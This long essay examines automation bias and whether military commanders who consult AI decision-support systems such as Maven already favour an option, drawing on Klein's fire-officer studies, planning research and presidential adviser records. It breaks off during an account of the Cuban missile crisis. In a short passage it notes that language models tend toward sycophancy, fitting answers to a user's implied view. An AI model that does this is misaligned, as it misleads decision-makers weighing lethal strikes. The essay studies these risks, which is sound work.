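# Automation Bias and Advice-Seeking in Military Decisions: Whether Those Who Consult an AI Already Prefer an Option

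## What military AI advisers do and why the order of deciding and asking matters

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers people assessments, targets or courses of action, which they may accept or reject. The United States, Israel and Ukraine use such systems in war, and their users range from analysts who search drone footage to commanders who authorise strikes. Researchers worry that these users will trust a system when it is wrong or dismiss it when it is right. Which error is more likely depends partly on what the user thought before asking. An officer with no opinion is more open to the answer than one who already favours a plan, and an officer who has already decided may consult the system only to have its answer on record.

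*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo (Rosen and Anderson-Samways), describes how a consultation might run. Intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in their area. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. A targeting analyst picks one target and asks for strike options. When she learns that the target is about to move, she asks again for options that use only forces already in position. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with a new harm estimate. The commander, with a military lawyer at hand, must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

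A commander who has wanted this strike since the target first appeared on the list will probably see the larger blast radius as a problem to fix, and ask for a different angle of attack. A commander who has wanted to wait can read the same line as the reason to call the strike off. A commander who came on duty ten minutes ago sees identical output but has little to judge by except the ranking and the confidence level. This newcomer is badly placed to notice if the harm estimate is too low, while the commander who wanted to strike has a motive to discount an estimate that is accurate and alarming.

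### Four things the software produces

Computerised decision aids are decades old. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give the example of a program that uses a fixed formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and her co-authors also distrust the word "support", because a system can weaken the human's role as well as strengthen it.

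Target identification is the oldest military use of the newer kind of AI adviser. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. While most American surveillance was pointed at his compound, software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that detects objects in images and video, picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. The software detected the vehicle before any American had formed an opinion about it, although a commander in the middle of a raid was presumably expecting threats.

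Intelligence summaries condense material that senior officers have no time to read, so the officers cannot see what has been left out. The documented case is Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside the Maven Smart System, the contractor Palantir's platform for combining the military's data. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays the BBC's sources, who said that Claude and other models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

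Course-of-action generation starts from a goal and produces ways to reach it. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon official's demonstration of the Maven system, which turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available forces and presented a commander with options. Someone who asks for strike options has usually already decided that the target warrants a strike, and the options may not include doing nothing.

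Open conversation with a language model has no fixed task. The Pentagon runs a portal for general-purpose chatbots, GenAI.mil, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that officials announced the two additions on 31 August 2026. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, worry about products that vendors present as an all-purpose "battle buddy". A chat window can lead operators to think of the software as a companion and use it for tasks that nobody has tested. An operator's existing preference can also show in the wording of the question, which matters because language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to the user's stated or implied view.

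One platform can do several of these jobs. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. An officer might therefore see a detection, a summary and a list of options on the same screen within an hour, starting with no opinion and forming a firm one by the time the options appear.

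### What is publicly known about their use

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. In May 2024 it signed a five-year contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that the platform become a "program of record", which gives it its own line in the defence budget. His memo is quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers. By that month every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

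Official statements about the use of AI in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, give few details. In a video on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, but he named no system. He also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he repeated that "humans are always in the loop" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). His written testimony to the Senate in May, *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (Cooper, 2026), reports more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days and does not mention AI. Cooper said who gives the order, but not how often a commander overruled the software or what the commander thought before looking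 at it.

Press reports claim more, but on weaker evidence. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post account in which two unnamed people familiar with the programme said that Maven, with Claude, had generated hundreds of possible targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The government ordered Claude's removal after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in October an official confirmed to the BBC that the Pentagon no longer used the company's products. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* reports that confirmation and cites unnamed sources who said that Claude had supported operations against Iran until the week before.

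Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* summarises an interview in which Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have replaced Anthropic's at the Pentagon. He also says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If this supplier's claim is right, the planner has on average about 14 seconds for each strike.

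The most serious disputed case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other reports give different totals. The New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry blamed outdated intelligence. As relayed in TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*, a wall had separated the school from a neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar says that account is inaccurate and thinks human error is likely, but defers to the final report. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Minab is therefore not yet evidence of excessive trust in a machine, because an outdated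 database entry can also mislead someone working without AI.

Israel's two best-known systems, Gospel and Lavender, generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Accounts differ on how closely people checked the results. Probasco and her co-authors cite reporting by the magazine +972 that Israeli forces supervised the systems extensively before October 2023 but afterwards stopped reviewing targets individually. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study that compares West Point cadets with the general public, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. There is little information about the 2026 war beyond a claim in Sky News Arabia's *مسؤول أميركي*, with no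 named source, that Israel used AI to analyse Iranian communications when planning the killing of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader.

Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva. Kahn and colleagues describe these systems as consolidating data from battlefield sensors, letting users query the data and providing algorithmic recommendations.

Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can rarely tell what part a system played in a particular strike. Suppliers may know little more. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. Policy also has a gap, because the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out.

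### The errors and their names

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms, commission and omission errors. Algorithm aversion means relying on such a system less than its accuracy warrants. Two other habits affect how people use advice from any source, human or machine.

| Term | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error (automation bias) | Acting on wrong automated advice although contrary evidence was available | An officer approves a strike on a "command post" although the latest drone image shows a clinic. |
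| Omission error (automation bias) | Failing to act because the automated system gave no alert | An air-defence crew lets an approaching drone through because the display stayed quiet. |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting an algorithm's advice although it is as good as or better than the alternative | A logistics staff goes back to planning convoys by hand after one bad route from software with a better record than its own. |
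| Confirmation-seeking | Choosing questions, sources or advisers likely to support what one already believes | A commander who wants to attack asks only for signs that the enemy is about to move. |
| Anchoring | Staying too close to the first figure or option considered | An analyst who first guessed 200 defenders moves only to 250 when sound evidence points to 600. |

Agreeing with a machine is not in itself a sign of bias. An officer who follows a system with an excellent record, and has no evidence against it at the time, has made a reasonable choice even if the output turns out to be wrong.

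The labels are harder to apply to real events than to invented ones. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. But a crew already convinced that the aircraft was hostile might have ignored a human lookout just as readily. The cause would then be attachment to a first judgement, not distrust of machines. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the crew believed before they received the identification.

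### Three states of the person who asks

A person who consults an AI system may have no view, a prior preference or a settled decision. A prior preference is the option the person leans towards before receiving advice, whether or not they have told anyone. It becomes a settled decision once they no longer expect advice to change it.

Users with no view of their own to compare with an AI's output are more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Checking the output also takes time that a fast campaign may not allow. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have "exceedingly small" windows in which to review targets.

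People who already prefer an option typically err by giving too little weight to a machine that is right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that operators are more likely to accept output that matches their expectations than to scrutinise it. They therefore question mainly the output that contradicts them, so a prior preference protects against bad advice only when the advice points the other way. A commander who leans towards striking and receives a mistaken recommendation to strike will probably go ahead, and he may do so with very little trust in the software.

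A commander who has already decided is tempted to consult an AI for support. The AI's answer can no longer change the decision, but it can raise the commander's confidence, reassure a doubtful superior or add to the record. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. If he had already decided on war, he could probably have taken almost any ambiguous reply as approval.

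The log entry "system recommended strike, commander approved" could describe an officer who deferred to the software, one who agreed with it, or one who never intended to consider its advice. These officers differ in what they would have done if the system had recommended holding fire, which the log does not show. Recording the commander's leaning before the output appears would help distinguish these cases, as would a comparison with similar officers who received the opposite advice.

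The three states are points on a scale, and a person can move along it during a single consultation. The analyst in the example at the start may have no opinion about any target on the ranked list. Once she picks the top entry and asks for strike options, she has a preference, which came from the software's ranking. When the target prepares to move, she assumes there will be a strike and asks which forces in position could hit it. People can also move the other way, as when they see a new image of children in a courtyard and reconsider a decision that everyone in the room had thought was final. People in the same chain of command can also be at different points on the scale. A commander with no view may be reading options that an analyst requested after she had made up her mind.

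## How commanders come to prefer an option before they ask

Many experienced commanders have an action in mind almost as soon as they understand what is happening, so the questions they then ask a colleague or a machine are about an option they already favour. The best-known account of this is the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s from interviews with fire officers.

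### From recognition to a first option

According to Klein's *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997), a report for the US Army, a commander first sees the situation as an example of a familiar type. That recognition gives him a sense of what will happen next, which signs matter, which goals are realistic and what people usually do in such cases. Often he simply takes the usual action. If something looks odd, he first tries to build a story that explains the evidence. If he doubts the action, he imagines carrying it out, looks for flaws and tries to repair them. He drops the action only if he cannot repair a flaw, and then turns to the next most typical one. He stops at the first option that would work and does not search for the best.

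Suppose a company comes under fire from a treeline. Its commander recognises a small delaying force and thinks of sending a platoon round the left flank. He pictures the move, sees that the platoon would have to cross an open field, and adds smoke. He will consider the right flank only if smoke cannot cover the field, and he never compares the two flanks side by side. He has preferred the left flank since he first thought of it, which may be less than a minute after the first shot.

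The original evidence comes from Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. They interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it on a timeline, asking what the officer had known at each moment and what else he could have done. This produced 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently. Officers had made about four in five of these decisions in under a minute. The researchers then coded how the officer had reached each decision.

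| How the officer arrived at the action | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type or, in three cases, to one remembered incident | 127 | 81% |
| Weighed two or more options against each other | 18 | 12% |
| Invented a response to an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |
| Chose from options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0% |

A commander using software that generates courses of action does what the last row describes, which the fire officers never did. An officer who works as they did would already have his own option in mind when he saw the software's list.

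These counts depend on memory and judgement. The officers seldom felt they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives. An officer who compared two options for three seconds might well have forgotten doing so by the interview. The team also did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. In the study's favour, the interviewers asked first about deliberate comparison and looked for other explanations only when the officer could not describe any.

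The exception was a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had faced. Several departments shared the work, at first with no clear commander, and they made many of their decisions in consultation. The study's table classes 8 of the 22 decisions there as deliberate comparisons, but its text gives the share as roughly 59%. Either figure is far above the 10 of 134 decisions at all the other incidents, so the habit of choosing an option without comparing it to others seems to depend on having seen something similar before.

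A commander can also abandon an early preference quickly. One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit together as they would in a typical fire.

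Later studies extended the finding to soldiers and sailors. Klein reports that experienced people in several fields, including tank platoon leaders and brigade-level planners, relied on recognition at 50% to 95% of decision points. In real air-defence incidents on US Navy Aegis cruisers, officers compared options less than 5% of the time. Much of this evidence again consists of people's accounts of their own thinking, and much comes from Klein's group.

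In a chess experiment on the quality of first ideas, 16 skilled players thought aloud about four positions each, and researchers recorded the first move they mentioned for each position. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing. Of the 64 first moves, 41 were moves the grandmasters had approved, compared with about 10 expected by chance. An expert's early preference is therefore some evidence that an option is good, and a human or machine adviser who contradicts it is not necessarily a better guide. The finding may apply less well to commanders, because they cannot see the whole situation as chess players can.

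Klein does expect people to compare options when they are inexperienced, have plenty of time, must justify the choice to others or must settle a disagreement within a team. A headquarters that plans strikes days ahead, with lawyers in the room, meets several of these conditions.

### Where the commander's preference enters formal planning

The US Army's official planning method, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. A headquarters receives a mission, the staff analyses it, and planners develop several courses of action. They wargame each course against the enemy's likely moves and compare the results. The commander approves a course at the sixth step, and the staff then writes the orders. But the commander's preference can shape the plan well before the formal approval.

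A commander's preference can enter planning with the initial guidance, when he tells the staff how much time to spend and which steps to shorten. A commander who already prefers an option has good reason to shorten the search for alternatives. After the staff has analysed the mission, he describes how he pictures the operation, and the planners build their courses of action to fit that description. He can also skip the search by giving them a directed course of action, a single plan to work out in detail.

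A commander's preference can also enter, less visibly, through the evaluation criteria. Staffs score each course of action on criteria such as speed and protection, and weight each criterion by importance, following the commander's guidance. Suppose a northern route scores 3 for speed and 1 for protection, and a southern route scores 1 and 3. North wins by 7 points to 5 if speed counts double, and south wins by the same margin if protection does. A commander who favours the northern route can therefore make it win by stressing speed in his guidance, without changing any scores. He may do so in good faith, since the need for speed may be why he favoured that route in the first place.

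A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff does not know the planning process well, early errors cause more and more trouble as the work continues. An unexamined preference is likely to spread through a plan in the same way. If a planner copies the commander's guidance into a request to an AI system, the options it returns will probably share the guidance's assumptions, and people who work on the plan later may not recognise those assumptions as one person's preference.

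### What staffs do in practice

Fallesen (1993), in *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research*, reviewed two decades of studies and training reports, mostly on division headquarters, and found that staffs did not follow the official planning procedures closely, partly because the procedures were vague and took more time than they had. Staffs did not always consider several alternatives. When they did, they did not always write down the ones they rejected, and later failed to remember them as fallback plans.

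Deciding early did not seem to make plans worse. Fallesen found that staffs who chose sooner than the manual prescribed, and who judged options one at a time until one was good enough, did as well as or better than those who followed doctrine. He recommended that the Army delete its advice to remain unbiased and avoid early decisions. Matching the staffs who followed doctrine may be a modest standard, since he also reports that over 60% of the units in one Army training programme produced unsatisfactory plans. His finding is also about the quality of plans, so it does not show whether a staff that has decided early will still listen to an outside adviser.

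More recent observations come from the National Training Center, where US Army brigades fight simulated battles. According to The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions* (2020), many commanders there give the staff a single directed course of action to save planning time, though the article gives no count. It reports that the resulting plan is hard to adapt when the enemy does something the plan didn't anticipate. In fewer than 10% of battles, task-force command posts displayed or referred to the points at which the commander might have to choose again. A commander whose plan contains no such points has little occasion to ask an adviser about alternatives until the plan is already failing.

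The preference behind a plan may be the staff's rather than the commander's. Fallesen lists too little involvement by the commander among the common failings, which leaves the staff to form a view and persuade the commander to accept it. In ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, John Schmitt, a former US Marine officer, recalls an unwritten rule that the staff presented its preferred course as the middle option. The battalion commander once chose the outlandish alternative because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in that day's exercise. This is one officer's anecdote, but it shows how a formal comparison can take place after the people running it have made up their minds.

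Schmitt and Klein later designed a planning method based on this. The commander names a preferred course at the start, and the staff spends its time testing and improving it. The commander's preference is therefore known before the staff or its software begins work. The Swedish Army adopted a version of the method.

### How the leading option colours new information

People who already prefer an option also tend to interpret new information in its favour before they make a final choice. The psychologist J. Edward Russo and his colleagues named this effect predecisional distortion. They study it by giving people facts about two options one at a time. After each fact, participants rate which option it favours and how strongly, then say which option is now ahead. A separate group rates the same facts without having to choose, as a neutral baseline. Distortion is the difference between the two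 groups' ratings, and is positive when it favours the leading option.

For example, officers might rate a weather report on a nine-point scale, where 1 strongly favours a southern route and 9 strongly favours a northern one. If neutral readers rate the report 5, officers who lean north rate it 6, and officers who lean south rate it 4, both groups of officers show a distortion of one point. Both have taken the report into account and would say they had weighed it fairly.

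Small shifts like these can build on each other. The first information to arrive gives one option a slight lead, the next fact seems to favour that option a little more than it should, and the lead grows. Two officers could read the same ten reports in different orders and each become confident in a different route. An analyst whose first preference came from a system's ranked list may interpret the system's later updates in favour of that option.

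*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people heard from an AI adviser after stating a choice. The 81 participants, all members of the public, read short descriptions of patients, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A computer voice then agreed or disagreed, following a script, and the participants chose again. Over 648 trials, they changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the voice disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and hardly changed after disagreement.

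The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the gap in revisions does not prove it, because nobody has a reason to abandon a diagnosis that has just received support. The confidence ratings are more suggestive. Advice that is good enough to raise confidence when it agrees ought to lower confidence in the original choice when it disagrees. But the second rating applied to whichever diagnosis the person finally chose, so the average after disagreement mixes people who held firm with people who switched. The study also scored no diagnosis as correct, so it cannot distinguish stubbornness from good judgement. It does show that agreement leaves people surer of a view they already held, even when the agreement comes from a script that would have endorsed any of the three diagnoses.

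### What a commander goes looking for

Commanders can distort information they already have, and they can also search selectively for information that confirms what they believe. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues draw on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who treats biased search as one part of confirmation bias, alongside biased interpretation and biased memory. He sees confirmation bias as mostly unintentional. It grows stronger when people are firmly committed to a belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when the source seems credible and when they want a particular conclusion to be true. An officer who has argued for a strike in front of colleagues and is reading patchy intelligence on a system he trusts meets all of these conditions.

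Searching for information about a favoured option is not always biased, because the search can show that the option is a bad one. An officer who prefers the northern bridge will ask for pictures of it, and the pictures may show that it has collapsed. But they will not show that the southern bridge is empty and unguarded, because he did not ask about it. A commander can therefore ask an AI system honest questions about the option he prefers and still never learn of a better one.

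Fire officers sometimes looked for signs that would show they were wrong. One officer interviewed by Klein and colleagues directed water at what he believed was the heart of a fire and waited for white smoke, which shows that a fire is going out. When none had appeared after about 30 seconds, he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was. Experience had led him to prefer an action and to expect it to work within a certain time.

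The military evidence is less direct. Fallesen reports that planners often failed to verify their assumptions or assess the quality of their information, and that better planners tried to find out how their plans could go wrong. These findings fit selective search, but they fit haste and poor training equally well. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to know which option each officer favoured, then count requests for information about that option and its rivals. If officers neglected both equally, the problem would be poor checking in general, not attachment to a favourite.

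### Who chooses to ask

People choose whether to consult an AI system, so the discussion so far does not show that most of those who do already have a preference. Confident officers may see no need to ask, which would leave the system's users less decided than their colleagues. But officers who want backing for a decision may be especially keen to ask, which would make users more likely to have a preference already.

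The share of commanders who already prefer an option when they consult an AI can depend greatly on why they ask. In a hypothetical group of 100 commanders, 60 lean towards an option and 40 have no view. If 30% of the first group and 75% of the second consult an AI, 18 of the 48 who ask already have a preference, or 38%. If those with a preference want support for it, and 60% of them ask but only 30% of the others do, the share doubles to 36 of 48, or 75%.

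Most experiments on reliance skip the choice of whether to consult an AI. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, point out that researchers typically give people an AI tool and measure how far they defer to it, although at work people may choose not to use it. Röthlingshöfer's participants, for instance, heard the computer's recommendation on every trial whether they wanted it or not. Such experiments measure how people react to advice on average, and those who would have asked for it may react differently.

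Yu, Talwalkar and their co-authors interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about why professionals use or avoid these tools. Several said that experienced practitioners trust their own expertise over a recommendation. A public-sector participant called AI output "just another piece of information", less persuasive than personal stories and past experience. Others mentioned errors, opaque reasoning and uncertainty about who is accountable for mistakes. One participant from law objected that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. Participants were more positive about chatbots, which allow a back-and-forth.

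These answers make it plausible that confidence in their own judgement makes people less interested in machine advice, but they do not show how often that happens. The study recruited people who already worked with AI tools, or who had studied those who did, so its sample also has a selection problem. None of the participants was a soldier, and interviews about general habits cannot show whether someone already preferred an option when they opened the software.

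An experiment could directly measure whether officers already prefer an option before they consult an AI. Officers would study a scenario, privately record which option they favoured and how sure they were, and then choose whether to consult the system. Some would receive its advice regardless of their choice. Comparing those who asked with those who did not would show whether the two groups start with different preferences and whether they respond differently to the same advice.

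Military officers do not always choose whether to consult an AI. When a platform shows a ranked list of options on every screen in a headquarters, confident and undecided officers both see it. Self-selection then occurs in the follow-up questions, because each officer still decides whether to ask for more options, for the evidence behind the top one, or for nothing.

### How many commanders already lean towards an option

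Experienced commanders facing a familiar kind of tactical problem probably usually prefer an option before they ask. The figures of 81% for fire officers and 50% to 95% across other fields suggest this, as does the speed of the decisions. If commanders can recognise a response in less than a minute, most will have one in mind before they finish typing a question.

These percentages measure how often people reached decisions by recognition, whether or not anyone gave advice, so they don't show how many commanders have already decided when they consult an AI. The people studied also had long experience, and the pumping-station fire suggests that the share falls sharply in unusual events. Junior analysts, or a staff facing a type of war it has not fought before, may well have no preference. The same goes for anyone looking at a target that software found first, as in the Barisha raid.

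The strength of these early preferences is even less certain. The officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house dropped his plan within moments, whereas a commander who has briefed a plan to his superiors may defend it for days. Both count as having a prior preference, but only the commander is close to a settled decision. Fallesen's review includes data on how soon planning teams reached an initial preference, but it is more than 30 years old and predates the systems now in use.

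## Why leaders consult advisers after they have decided

Leaders who no longer expect to change their minds still ask for advice because they need other people to carry out the decision and defend it. These consultations look much like ones in which the advice could still change the decision, with the same people at the table and the leader asking them questions. The two kinds differ in what leaders ask and how they respond to objections.

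### What advice is for besides changing one's mind

Leaders have at least five reasons to ask for advice besides choosing between options. Each would leave signs an observer could look for.

| Reason for asking | What the leader wants | Signs that the consultation is not open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the plan | To find its flaws before the enemy does | The leader asks how the chosen plan could fail and repairs the faults, but does not ask what critics would do instead. |
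| Learning how to carry it out | Details of timing, forces and law | The leader invites specialists and asks when and how, never whether. Preparations have already begun. |
| Winning over colleagues | Support from people who could obstruct the plan | The leader argues more than he asks. He spends most time on those whose cooperation he needs, whatever they know about the subject. |
| Sharing blame | Other people's names attached to the decision | The leader wants a clear endorsement from people with standing, presses for unanimity and cites them afterwards. |
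| Building a record | Proof that he followed a proper process | The leader asks for written advice after giving the order, or asks questions whose answers he already knows. |

A leader who consults with an open mind asks the same questions about the rival options as about the favourite, and leaves enough time to act on the answers. Suppose a president is considering a Thursday airstrike on an airfield. He may well be undecided if he asks on Monday what the strike and a formal protest would each achieve, but he has almost certainly made up his mind if he asks on Wednesday night whether fog will delay the aircraft.

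These signs are only clues, because leaders often have several motives at once. A president may call a meeting mainly to win over a doubtful defence secretary but hear an objection that he cannot answer. Testing a plan comes closest to open consultation, because the leader may find a flaw he cannot repair and drop the plan, as Klein's fire officers did.

Advisers also play roles that have little to do with the merits of a policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, point out that advisers comfort leaders under stress, give them political cover and sometimes coerce them by threatening to protest in public. The researchers distinguish these roles from counsel, which they define as supplying information, interpreting the situation and recommending a policy. Their study is the main evidence that counsel affects what leaders do.

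### Whether advisers change what presidents do

Jost and colleagues collected records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which American presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy with advisers. About 29% were formal meetings of the National Security Council. The others were informal, and some involved only the president and one adviser. The researchers wanted to know whether presidents chose more aggressive policies when hawkish advisers, those inclined to see military force as effective and appropriate, did more of the talking.

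The team estimated how hawkish the 1,134 speakers at these meetings were by using a survey of American foreign-policy elites from the same period. It was too late to survey the speakers themselves, and judging their hawkishness by what they recommended at the meetings would have been circular. The team scored the survey respondents on 15 questions, for instance about using force to contain communism, and trained a statistical model to predict the scores from facts such as education, party and military service. They then applied the model to the speakers. They also adjusted for party, because Democrats became less hawkish during the early Cold War and Republicans became more hawkish.

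Each score estimates how hawkish people with a certain background tended to be. Two officials of the same age, party and career would get nearly the same score even if one wanted to bomb and the other to negotiate. But the scores do predict advice. In a random sample of 425 meetings, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflict than people at the 20th.

The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats and higher military spending to the use of force. With everything else equal, the model predicts 0.13 conflictual decisions per meeting with the most dovish set of advisers and 0.41 with the most hawkish. Moving the president's own hawkishness from the lowest score to the highest raises the prediction only from 0.25 to 0.26. These figures compare extremes, so the difference between two ordinary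 meetings would be much smaller. The result for presidents is weak evidence, since there were only eight of them and Eisenhower accounts for a third of the meetings.

A president who already wanted to use force could have invited hawks to the meeting, in which case his preference would explain both the advice and the decision. The researchers therefore controlled for the topics under discussion. They also found the same pattern in a separate analysis that ignored the meetings and compared the hawkishness of the council's principal members with the number of military disputes the United States entered each month. Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, so presidents were not simply hiring people who resembled them. These checks make it likely that advisers influenced decisions, although archival evidence cannot rule out every other explanation.

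An average effect across thousands of meetings doesn't show how often a president arrived undecided. Jost and colleagues accept that leaders sometimes know what they want to do and how to do it, and that no amount of discussion will then change their minds.

*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023) looks more closely at 270 meetings to see whether presidents were really consulting their advisers. About one in three of the president's contributions asked for advice or information. That share may overstate open consultation because the measure includes requests to clarify something another speaker has said, according to the supplementary appendix. A president who asked how many bombers were ready for tomorrow's raid would also count as seeking advice.

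The figures on dissent are more informative. Advisers disagreed with someone in 14% of their contributions, presidents did so in 10% of theirs, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. Advisers whose hawkishness differed greatly from the president's dissented more often. Presidents who only wanted approval would have had little reason to tolerate so much argument. However, some leaders invite a tame dissenter to create the appearance of debate. The appendix also reports less dissent under Johnson and Nixon, which fits historians' accounts of both men restricting argument among their advisers.

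Jost and colleagues found no significant evidence that presidents responded most to advisers who shared their hawkish or dovish views. The result does not support the idea that leaders listen only to advice that confirms what they already believe, though with only eight presidents, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

### What a leader can learn from advisers

In *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders (2017) argues that experienced leaders are better at monitoring their advisers, delegating to them and drawing on a range of views. She compares the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same officials advised George H. W. Bush and then his son. In her account, the son's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse, and their experience could not make up for his lack of it.

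Jost and his co-authors tested one implication of this argument. They compared the president's years in military, diplomatic and intelligence posts with the average for the advisers in the room. If experience makes leaders less susceptible to their advisers, hawks should have had less influence on presidents with more experience than their advisers. They found no significant difference. This does not refute Saunders, whose argument is largely about how well leaders gather and check information. Advice could influence an experienced president just as much, but in a better direction because he had checked it.

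The information that reaches a leader also depends on which departments give advice. *Informing the Leader* (Schub, 2022) analysed 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War. State Department officials spoke more than others about an adversary's politics, such as its unity and its will to fight, and they expressed more uncertainty. How long a population will tolerate a war is much harder to assess than military equipment, which analysts can photograph. Diplomats were still as likely as defence officials to favour aggressive policies. Together with the larger study, which Schub co-wrote, this suggests that advisers' posts affect what they know, while their personal outlook affects what they recommend.

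Schub gives the example of George W. Bush, who watched people in Basra react to the arrival of coalition troops in 2003 and reportedly asked, "why aren't they cheering?" Schub attributes his surprise to a decision process in which advice from the departments best able to judge Iraqi politics was limited. Leaders who consult advisers about how to carry out a decision generally run this risk, because military planners can answer every question about how to defeat an army without anyone asking who will govern the country afterwards.

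### Kennedy and Cuba, October 1962

At 8:45 a.m. on 16 October, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told President Kennedy that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy called his main advisers to a meeting at 11:45. On the tape of that meeting, he says the United States will certainly take out the missiles and treats the scale of the air attack as the open question.

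His instructions and private remarks that day suggest the same thing. According to the editors' introduction to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the morning meeting left the Pentagon to analyse a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, and the State Department to study how to act without alienating allies. After lunch Kennedy showed the photographs to Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962* recounts that he said the choice seemed to be to "go in by air and wipe them out" or to disable the missiles some other way. Stevenson urged him to try a peaceful solution first and followed up with a memo the next day.

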